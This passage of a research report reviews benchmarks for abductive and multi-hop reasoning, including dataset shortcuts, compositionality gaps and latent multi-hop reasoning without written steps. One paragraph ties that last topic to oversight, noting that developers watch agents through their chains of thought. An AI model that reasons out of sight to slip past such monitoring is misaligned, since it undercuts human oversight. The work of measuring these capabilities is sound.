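q(H) = (average of n(h) over the model's hypotheses) / (average of n(h) over the intended hypotheses)

Here n(h) is the number of times the proofs of the observations use the hypothesis h, and q is zero if any observation remains unexplained. In the example, the proofs use "dalpists are rainy" three times, "Jerry is a dalpist" four times and "dalpists are rompuses" three times, for an average of 10/3. If the model repeats the nine observations as its hypotheses, each one explains only itself, so the average is 1 and the score is 1 ÷ (10/3) = 0.3.

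Milder failures lower the score less. In an example with real animals, the intended answer has three hypotheses, each used three times. One candidate answer replaces "all rodents are mammals" with separate statements about rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary one about cats. Its five hypotheses are used ten times in total, an average of 2 instead of 3, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

Sun and Saparov justify the formula by assuming that theories with fewer axioms are more probable. They had three people with graduate-level science training choose the best of three candidate answers to each of 100 questions, and the formula's choice matched the majority's 79% of the time. These people were instructed to prefer concise answers, so the match is evidence that the formula measures conciseness, but not that concise explanations are more likely to be true.

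The paper reports results for five models from 2024 and early 2025. When only one statement was missing and the class tree had a height of four, Gemma3-27B explained all the observations in nearly half of the abduction questions, but only about 10% of those with a missing link between classes.

That doesn't necessarily mean Gemma was better at abduction. Suppose Nicole is large and not muffled, dalpists are large, twimpees aren't muffled, and twimpees are a distant subclass of dalpists. The intended answer is that Nicole is a twimpee. A model that overlooks the connection between the classes can answer that Nicole is both a twimpee and a dalpist, which is still correct under the lenient score. The other questions don't allow this shortcut as easily.

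With several statements missing, accuracy fell sharply as the trees grew. Every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% at height one to below 50% at height two, although the average number of missing statements rose only from 3 to 3.5. At height four, a question had about 47 given statements, 20 observations and between six and seven missing statements. Every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but strict accuracy and parsimony were extremely low.

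Common mistakes included reversing a rule ("rompuses are dalpists"), adding a narrower rule that the general one already covered, and repeating observations. On the taller trees, eight worked examples with trees of the same height improved strict accuracy and parsimony, but examples with the smallest trees made no significant difference. Rewriting the questions in more natural English changed little, so the stilted wording wasn't the main problem.

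### What a designer can specify

Liu and colleagues labeled 6,235 exam questions by type of reasoning. A language model proposed a label for each question, and three people reviewed it and decided by majority vote. Readers who draw the line between induction and abduction differently can still misinterpret the score.

A benchmark description is more informative when it states what the model receives, what is missing, and which hypotheses count as correct. For AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues recorded what each task gives the model, what the model has to infer, and why that inference is abductive. They did this for each task rather than for whole datasets, which matters for datasets such as EntailmentBank, where deleting a different sentence changes the kind of inference. A designer using CLUTRR would have to say whether the model gets the kinship rules, training stories from which to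 learn them, or neither.

Specifying which hypotheses count is just as important. In InAbHyD, the same answer can be fully correct on one score and wrong on another, and readers can't tell which score is being reported from whether a test is called "induction" or "abduction". If a question requires both a rule and a particular fact, as the unknown virus question does, the designer can score the two separately and report both scores.

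## Multi-hop questions: answers that depend on earlier answers

In the simplest multi-hop question, the answer depends on two relations, R₁(a, b) and R₂(b, c). The question includes a but not the bridge entity b, and the answer is c. In "Who succeeded the first president of Namibia?", a is Namibia, b is Sam Nujoma and c is Hifikepunye Pohamba.

Larger questions need a graph. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, draw a node for each single-hop question and an arrow between two nodes when the second question needs the first one's answer. The arrows can't form a loop, since no answer can depend on itself. One of their questions asks which currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died, and its graph is a chain:

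Billy Giles → Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling

Another graph branches. The question asks when the business that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in the country where Horndean is:

1. What is McDonaldization named after? McDonald's.
2. Which country is Horndean in? England.
3. When did the first McDonald's open in England? 1974.

Both questions have three hops, but the chain has a depth of three and the branching graph a depth of two.

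### Documents, memory and tools

A tester can supply documents that contain the answer, make the model answer from memory, or let it search and use other tools. With documents, the model has to find the right sentences and connect them. From memory, it has to know every fact and connect them itself. With search, it has to decide what to look up, and it can't look up the second fact until it has found the first.

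*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot et al., 2026) tested eleven models in all three ways on chemistry questions of one to four hops. The models did better, by up to 25.6 points, when they searched step by step than when they were given the paragraphs from which the question was written. This is surprising, because a search can at best find those same paragraphs. Input length probably doesn't explain the result, since the paragraphs for a four-hop question came to only about 750 tokens.

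The gains were largest for models without special training in reasoning. The search procedure makes a model write down what it has found and what information is still missing, so it may have helped mainly as a form of chain of thought. If so, comparing supplied documents with search also means comparing two ways of reasoning.

### Questions that needed only one hop

Zhilin Yang and colleagues released HotpotQA, the best-known early multi-hop benchmark, in 2018. It has about 113,000 questions, most of them written to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard version, the model gets those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones.

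One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to find that the reserve protects the bonobo, then that the bonobo was formerly called the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs provided is about an animal, and it gives the former name, so a reader can answer without checking which animal the reserve protects.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't connect two of them. It scored 67 F1, a measure of word overlap with the expected answer, while the best systems on the public leaderboard scored just under 70. The single-paragraph model still scored 52 when it saw only five words of each question, starting with the question word.

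People could take the same shortcut. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two necessary ones. The researchers then went through 100 such questions by hand:

- 27 really required two hops.
- 35 had irrelevant paragraphs that were too easy to rule out.
- 26 contained redundant clues, so part of the question was enough.
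- 8 had only one hop to begin with.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The 35 questions in the second group might well require two hops if the model had to search all of Wikipedia, where many animals have former names. So whether a question is multi-hop depends on both its wording and the documents provided with it.

Multiple-choice options create another shortcut. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the documents to each correct answer. A model that saw the question and options but none of the documents scored 68%, while one that also read the documents scored 70%. If a question asks for a city and only two of the ten options are cities, a model can rule out the other eight without reading the documents.

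Using harder irrelevant paragraphs helped only to a limited extent. When Min and colleagues chose irrelevant paragraphs specifically to fool their single-paragraph model, its score fell from 67 to 47, but it rose to 60 after they retrained the model on paragraphs of the same kind.

### Closing the shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues give a simple argument for why shortcuts matter more in longer questions. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the earlier ones, with probability r. As the question gets longer, pᵏ shrinks but r doesn't. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, reasoning through every step is more accurate than the shortcut on two hops (64% to 50%) but less accurate on four (41% to 50%).

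Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, a set of about 25,000 questions with two to four hops, to keep r low. They started from single-hop questions in five existing datasets and paired those where the answer to one appeared in the other. They then deleted that answer from the second question and discarded the pair if trained models could still find the second question's answer among ten paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. The irrelevant paragraphs in the final test came from the pool of paragraphs that answer other questions, so they looked as useful as the relevant ones. They also made sure that no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph appeared in both the training and the test data.

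A single-paragraph model scored 65 F1 on HotpotQA and 32 on MuSiQue. It would have scored 59 on MuSiQue without the filter for disconnected pairs, and 85 with an ordinary random split into training and test data. Much of a trained model's apparent multi-hop reasoning can therefore be memory of questions that overlap between the training and test data.

The comparison also casts doubt on whether 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset from the year before, tests multi-hop reasoning. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a single-hop model scored 8.7 points lower on it than on HotpotQA, and presents this as a sign that many of its questions require several hops. But Trivedi and colleagues' single-paragraph model scored 60 on it, and another model picked out the supporting paragraphs almost perfectly without seeing the questions.

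One of Trivedi and colleagues' systems split each question into single-hop questions and answered them in order. Its F1 score was 57.9 on two hops, 47.9 on three and 28.1 on four. If we treat F1 as a probability, the two-hop score implies a per-hop accuracy of p = √0.579 ≈ 0.76, which predicts 44 on three hops and 34 on four. A second system, which read everything and answered at once, scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. We would expect this from a model that mostly uses shortcuts, though the system may also have had other strengths on the longer questions.

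In 2021, people scored 78 on MuSiQue and the best system scored about 50. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which tests models on 2,417 of its questions. More than half of these have only two hops, so the overall score is a poor measure of performance on longer chains. The filters also removed only questions that the models of 2021 could answer by shortcuts. A current model may have memorized when Napoleon occupied Vienna, or may have been trained on MuSiQue itself. Astaraki and colleagues deal with this by first removing questions that their models can answer without documents. Testers have to repeat this check for each new generation of models.

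### The compositionality gap

To rule out missing knowledge as the reason for a wrong answer, one can ask about each hop separately and keep only the two-hop questions where the model gets both right. The share of these that it still gets wrong as a whole is the compositionality gap:

gap = 1 − P(whole question right | every hop right)

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022. They found that GPT-3 models often failed two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics even when they answered both single-hop questions correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models and more kinds of hops in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* In their notation, the first hop is f(x) and the second is g(f(x)). For example, f might turn a word into its antonym and g might translate the antonym into Spanish, or f might map a park to its country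 and g might map the country to its capital.

On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). But the 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one, so size alone didn't seem to close the gap. Writing out steps helped more. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, although the two may differ in other ways. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it.

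These prompts contained ten input-output pairs, such as "bogus" and "auténtico", followed by a new input. The model also had to work out what the pairs had in common, which is induction and is probably harder for two functions than for one. But the gap also appears when the question is in ordinary words. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three small models on 20 two-hop questions. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 to 14 of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the phrasing. They often stopped one hop early, for example giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. Larger models can make some hops without writing anything down, as Gemini 3 Pro did on 60% of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*.

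### Four hops with every step annotated

The most detailed data on individual steps comes from Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*. They extended two-hop questions from MuSiQue to four hops using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a database of facts from Wikipedia. At least one hop in each question involves numbers. Ten students spent about 300 hours checking and correcting the results, which left 967 questions. Each comes with its four single-hop questions, their answers, and the graph that connects them.

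One question goes like this:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. Which country was Shaw a citizen of? Ireland.
3. How many different committees of three can one form from seven people? 35.
4. Which Irish political party dates from 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

The model is given only the combined question and chooses among Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. Step 4 depends on the answers to steps 2 and 3, and step 2 depends on the answer to step 1, so the depth is three.

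Gu and colleagues also asked the four single-hop questions separately, each with four options and with the correct answers to the earlier steps filled in. The table gives some of their results in percent. The "product" column, calculated for this report, is the four step accuracies multiplied together.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
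| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 89.8 | 66.4 | 72.1 | 49.0 | 21.1 | 39.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, direct | 94.6 | 91.9 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 57.3 | 52.0 |

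"Direct" means different things in different rows. When told to give only the answer, GPT-5.4 wrote 13 tokens on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 611, so Claude was often still reasoning in writing.

The last step is clearly the hardest. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck in combining several facts, but the models had the correct earlier answers at step 4, so they didn't have to carry anything over. A simpler explanation is that the last questions are harder in themselves. In the example, step 4 requires a subtraction and the founding dates of several parties, which is arguably two hops by itself.

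When the models had to use their own earlier answers instead, the average error rate on step 4 under direct answering rose by 4.7 points, to 33.0%. This rise is surprisingly small given how often they got earlier steps wrong, so a wrong early answer must often have left the last answer unaffected. In the Shaw question, for example, all four options are Irish parties, so a model that has never heard of *Candida* can skip the first two steps.

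### Multiplying the steps

If the four steps succeed or fail independently, the model gets all of them right with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

This product is Trivedi and colleagues' pᵏ with a different probability for each step. It applies to both chains and branching graphs, because every step has to succeed in either case. For GPT-5.4 answering directly, the product is 0.856 × 0.870 × 0.848 × 0.661, or about 42%, but the model got 49% of the full questions right. With chain of thought, the product is 66%, and the model got 71% right.

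Guessing explains much of the difference. A model that goes wrong partway through still has a one-in-four chance of picking the right option. The step accuracies also include lucky guesses, so we have to remove those before multiplying. If a model solves a step with probability k and otherwise guesses at random, it scores p = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (p − 0.25)/0.75. For GPT-5.4, the four values of k are about 0.81, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.55, and their product is 0.29. The model would guess on the other 71% of questions and get a quarter of them right, for a total score of 47%. The same calculation for chain of thought gives 68%. Both are within about three points of the real scores.

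Errors also tend to occur together, while multiplying the step scores assumes they are independent. Suppose a model knows everything about half the topics in a test and nothing about the rest. Ignoring guesses, it would score 50% on every step and 50% on the full questions, but the product of four steps would be only 6%. A model can't get all four steps right more often than it gets the weakest one right, so GPT-5.4 gets all four right somewhere between zero and 66% of the time.

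Hints in the options raise the score further, but failures to combine the single-hop answers lower it. When models answered directly, they got an average of only about 60% of the full questions right even if they had answered all four single-hop questions correctly. By Press and colleagues' definition, that is a compositionality gap of about 40%, and the real gap is probably larger because some of the correct answers were guesses.

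The product formula ignores this problem, so its near-agreement with GPT-5.4's score is partly a coincidence. Suppose GPT-5.4 is typical and its errors are independent. Then it gets every step right in 42% of the questions and answers 60% of those correctly, which accounts for only 25 of its 49 points. The other 24 must come from questions where it gets at least one step wrong. If its errors tend to fall on the same questions, it gets every step right more often, but some of the score must still come from guesses or hints. Claude Opus 4's score is below the product, so the difficulty of combining steps seems to outweigh the help from the options. The same is true of two of the other 14 models for which Gu and colleagues give direct step accuracies.

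Chain of thought raised accuracy by about 22 points when the model had all four steps right, but made almost no difference when it had three of them wrong. This makes sense because writing out the steps can help a model combine facts but can't supply missing ones. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 26% when it answered directly, which is about chance, and 56% with chain of thought. Training it on 10,296 similar questions raised its direct score to about the same level.

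Scores are much lower without answer options. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the expected answer 23% of the time when answering directly and 27% with chain of thought. Exact matching understates what models can do, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 21% to 15% with chain of thought, but Gu and colleagues read its responses and found that they often contained the answer within a long text.

### Hops across tools

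In many practical tasks, each hop is a call to a tool. To find out where a late order is, a customer service agent might look up the customer's record, take the tracking number from it, and enter that number in the delivery company's system. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with more than 8,000 small programs that query databases on 62 subjects. A model can't pass by recalling or guessing the answer, because the testers first rerun its tool calls to check that they retrieved all the necessary information. If they did, another language model judges the answer.

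The multi-hop questions require two to five calls, but the average is 2.04, so most require just two. If errors are independent, the score should be close to the square of the score on single calls. These are the results in percent for five of the models:

| Model | Single call | Single call, squared | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4 | 49.6 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
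| Granite 4 Small | 50.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.5 | 22.6 | 32.7 |

Three of the models come very close to the prediction, and the other two beat it by a wide margin. The single-call and multi-hop questions are different, so some of this may be luck. But a model that uses tools can also recover from mistakes by trying again when a call returns an error or an empty result, and the formula doesn't account for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made an average of 4.3 calls per multi-hop question, about twice as many as necessary, whereas Granite 4 Small made 2.0.

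Naik and colleagues report that every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half its accuracy as the chains got longer. Ordinary errors can produce a drop that large, even if a model has no special weakness in long chains. If its errors were independent, a model that gets 60% of single calls right would score 36% on two hops and 13% on four, losing almost two-thirds of its accuracy between two hops and four.

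Models often failed to use a value from one call's result in the next call. On 790 multi-hop questions that required this, GPT-5.5 did it 60% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 25%, and Llama-3.3-70B 8%. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.1 calls on multi-hop questions, so it usually never reached the second hop.

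## Multi-hop questions answered without written steps

A language model asked which river runs through Mozart's birthplace may first write "Mozart was born in Salzburg". Models produce text one token at a time, and everything they have written so far becomes input for the next token. Once the model has written "Salzburg", it only has to name the river that runs through Salzburg, so the two-hop question has become two one-hop questions. A test of latent multi-hop reasoning, where the model combines the facts internally, therefore has to require an immediate answer.

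These questions matter in practice because developers watch AI agents for misbehavior partly by reading their chains of thought. This works best if the agents can't do much reasoning without writing it down, and combining two facts is about the simplest reasoning they might do without written steps.

Some papers use "latent" differently. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) calls a task latent if the model has to rely on memory instead of supplied documents. But the models in that paper write out the articles they recall before answering. This is a chain of thought, and the models did consistently worse without it.

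Telling a model to answer directly isn't always enough, since some models still wrote out their reasoning on Omanic. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* combined this instruction with a restricted output format that kept models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

### Ruling out memory

Even an immediate answer may come from memory, for example if the training text mentioned Mozart growing up near the Salzach. To avoid this, in 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. On the remaining questions, the best models could combine about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

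The training text is so large that it is hard to be sure such a filter catches everything. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by making up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then fine-tuned (further trained) four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

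The models learned the separate facts and could combine them in a chain of thought. Without one, their accuracy on the 243 new questions was no better than chance. The researchers could also inspect two of the models' answer probabilities, and the correct city was no more probable than a random city from the test.

The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B about 20 facts at a time, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked who created that person's favorite language. The model had to know from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such sets, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It therefore knew both facts for about 65% of the questions and combined them in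 roughly three out of ten of those cases. That rate is low, but the model must have combined the facts itself, because no document could have stated who created Nadia's favorite language.

Llama 3 8B also had some success answering questions that required two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model trained on Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to associate Russ directly with Showing. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude this shortcut.

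### Two hops, three hops and four

By early 2026, the best models could do much more than this with real facts. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026) uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Most of the questions go through a number like this, so the first and last entities are unlikely to be related. Greenblatt also made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

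Some models did much better when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens. The table gives Greenblatt's results in percent. A two-hop question requires one connection between facts and a three-hop question requires two, so the last column shows the two-hop score squared, which is the three-hop score we would expect if each connection succeeded independently.

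| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Two-hop score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46 | 18 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

The prediction is close to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions. On four hops the predicted accuracy is about 22%, but every model scored at or near chance. So Gemini 3 Pro seems to have hit a limit somewhere after the third hop, rather than just accumulating errors. The four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways, since many involved obscure facts such as the day of the month on which an actress was born. Missing knowledge probably isn't the main reason for the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, yet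 it did worse than Opus 4 without written steps.

Greenblatt also tested whether the difficulty comes from recalling several facts or from recalling them in sequence. Adding up the answers to several questions requires many facts, but a model can recall them in parallel because none depends on another. Models were better at this than at questions with as many hops, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt expected. Even with six numbers to add, Gemini 3 Pro's answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time.

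Adding one dependent step to these sums made them much harder. Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two recalled numbers 89.0% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 85.7% of the time. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that can't explain such a large drop in models that know the periodic table.

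Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt tried to prevent it by writing the beginning of the model's reply, showing it 20 worked examples, and limiting its output to 20 tokens. Greenblatt also counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. The model might still have reasoned in a way that the service didn't report. Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%, partly because hidden reasoning should have led to better results on four-hop questions. The unusual setup could also have lowered the scores.

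### One pass through the layers

A limit on the number of hops makes sense given how these models work. Almost all of them are Transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and pass it through a stack of layers in a fixed order. Each layer can add information from the model's stored knowledge or from earlier tokens. In the Mozart question, early layers have to add information about Salzburg at the word "birthplace" before later layers can retrieve the river that runs through the city.

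The order of the layers matters because information can't pass from a later layer back to an earlier one. If the model works out "Salzburg" in layer 20 but can find Salzburg's river only in layer 10, it can't complete the second step. Filler tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't remove this limit, because each token still goes through the same layers and the result from layer 20 at one token can't reach layer 10 at the next. Writing out "Salzburg" gets around the limit because the word enters the model as a new token at the bottom layer.

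Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested how much the order matters in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Suppose the question is who leads a certain person's country of citizenship, and that country is Japan. Shi recorded the model's hidden state as it read "Japan" in a neutral sentence, then inserted that state at the end of the question's description of the country. Inserting it in the early-to-middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% that the models scored when the question named the country. Inserting it in the late layers didn't help.

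But storing facts in the wrong order of layers can't explain why models failed to combine two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that if models stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy would be around 50% instead of at chance. They also forced the right order on Llama 3 8B by training only the first 12 or so layers on the first facts and the next 12 on the second facts, but the model still couldn't combine them. Training the tenth layer to identify the bridge entity didn't help either, because the model learned to do this only for the questions in its training data.

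### Facts that were never a second hop

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, have a better explanation. They trained a small Transformer with eight layers from scratch on made-up entities and relations. The model learned every single fact, but the two-hop questions in its training data used only some of them. We can call these the practiced facts. The researchers then tested it on new two-hop questions of four kinds:

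| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | Clearly improved, but later |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | Near chance |
| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Near chance |

So the model could start from a fact it had never used in a two-hop question, but it couldn't finish with one.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to the different jobs done by the lower and upper layers. By layer 5, the model had usually worked out the bridge entity. When it learned a single fact, such as which river runs through Salzburg, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only had to turn it into output. A linear formula described almost everything that happened between layer 5 and the last layer. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to find the second fact, which they had learned to do only for facts that had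 been a second hop in training.

If larger models work the same way, this would explain a result that Balesni and colleagues found surprising and did not explain. When Llama 3 8B succeeded, the second hop was a real fact, such as who created Scala. That fact had probably appeared in many contexts in the model's original training data, including some that described Scala without naming it. The invented fact that Hay was born in Showing had never been a second hop. If this explanation is right, the model should fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one, but Balesni and colleagues tested only the opposite order.

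Shi trained models on invented facts about real people, for example that someone was now a citizen of Japan, and tested them on two-hop questions that used the new fact as the first hop. The models could repeat the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of the 213 questions, compared with 51–55% of the same chains with the original facts. After the training, their hidden state at "the country of citizenship" was no closer to the one for "Japan" than before. The training taught them to output "Japan" but not to represent the person's country as Japan in the layers where the second hop needs it.

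When Shi inserted the right hidden state at that point, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one form of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, so the second hop still worked. After Shi trained the models to produce that hidden state on their own, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with new facts reached 71%, higher than the 54% it got with facts it already knew. Balesni and colleagues had also tried to train the bridge directly, but their targets were the word the model should write or the form in which a word first enters the model. Shi tried both targets, and neither did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

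Neither problem seems to be a permanent limit of Transformers. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) got a small GPT-2-like model to combine facts it had not combined in training. They changed only the format of the training data, so that the single facts also appeared in the position where a second hop would use them. They kept the architecture the same and added no two-hop questions about those facts.

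### Answers that appear before the bridge

The layer-by-layer explanation implies that the bridge entity should be detectable at an earlier layer than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. They copied a hidden state from a multi-hop question into an unrelated prompt and checked which entity the model then named. They repeated this for every layer to find the earliest one at which each entity was detectable.

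On two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared before the answer, as expected. The bridge entity appeared at the subject of the question around layer 5 on average, and the answer appeared at the end of the question around layer 10. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared around layer 4, slightly before the first of the three bridge entities, which couldn't happen if the model worked through the hops in order.

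Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers retrieve many things related to the question at once, possibly including the answer, and that later layers select the one that fits. This early retrieval, which is a bit like intuition, had a stronger effect in the weaker model and on questions with more hops.

The selection of questions may exaggerate this. Liu and colleagues looked for the entities only in questions the model had answered correctly, and GPT-J got both the full question and all its single hops right for just 42 of 680 four-hop questions. A model that can't reliably do four hops will mostly succeed on questions with a shortcut, such as when the subject and the answer are from the same country. We would expect an early answer on such questions. So the study is good evidence that models can answer a four-hop question without doing four hops in order, but weaker evidence of how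 a model does four hops when there is no shortcut.

### Why some 8-billion-parameter models barely beat guessing

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a task that supplies the facts in the prompt. The model reads the birth years of three people, then three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". It has to complete the sentence "Bob was born in the year of". The names and years are random, so the model can't rely on memorized facts or associations. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy.

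Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Nearly all scored within five percentage points of chance, though they almost always found a birth year when the prompt stated it directly. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did better, at about 50%. They solved about a quarter of the questions if they guessed on the rest, but they would also score 50% if they had only learned to rule out one of the three years and guessed between the other two. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements.

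This seems to conflict with the results from Shi's models, which are no bigger but combined about half the facts they already knew. One reason for the difference is that Shi's models had far more training. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 15 times as much text as Allen-Zhu used for 8-billion-parameter models, and then trained it further to follow instructions, while Allen-Zhu deliberately tested models before any such training. Shi's questions were also about real people and countries, so associations could sometimes help, whereas they can't help a model guess which of three random years belongs to Bob.

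Models learn to answer multi-hop questions without written steps late in training, and only if they are fairly large. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a similar task, with complete lookup tables for every hop in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the birth-year task, so the two results are consistent.

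Allen-Zhu's result is still a problem for anyone who tests small models. If a model can barely answer the simplest two-hop questions without writing out steps, its score on a harder multi-hop benchmark answered the same way must come almost entirely from something other than multi-hop reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra

A model exceeded Greenblatt's limit of about three hops less than a year later. In September 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts that the models had to answer with their first token. Subramani ran each prompt 20 or 50 times per model, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens on any run.

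Four of the prompts are longer and shorter versions of the same question. The longest one starts with Albert Einstein's birthplace, goes to the longest river there, then to the national capital farthest downstream on that river, then to the inventor who gave the capital's airport its name. It asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The shorter versions start partway along the chain. These are the results in percent, with the letter count treated as a hop:

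| Starting point | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20 | 0 |

A model might also take a shortcut here, since few capitals have an airport named after an inventor and it could arrive at the right one without identifying the river in the question. But if GPT-6 Astra had always skipped that step, its accuracy wouldn't have fallen each time the chain got longer. The 20% at six hops is only four correct answers out of 20, and guessing the length of the surname might do about as well. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

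Subramani wrote many of the questions for this test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tests and also finds that Astra does much better than earlier models on tasks that require steps in sequence, including multi-hop lookups. Without written steps, Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks.

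The reason for the improvement is disputed. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which sends the hidden states through the same layers more than once. Looping would let the model find the second fact on the next pass even if it identified the bridge entity too late on the first. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, argues that repeated layers only add hidden computation, and that a larger model with more ordinary layers would get the same effect. OpenAI attributes Astra's results to greater intelligence rather than looping, but Subramani finds this explanation unconvincing.

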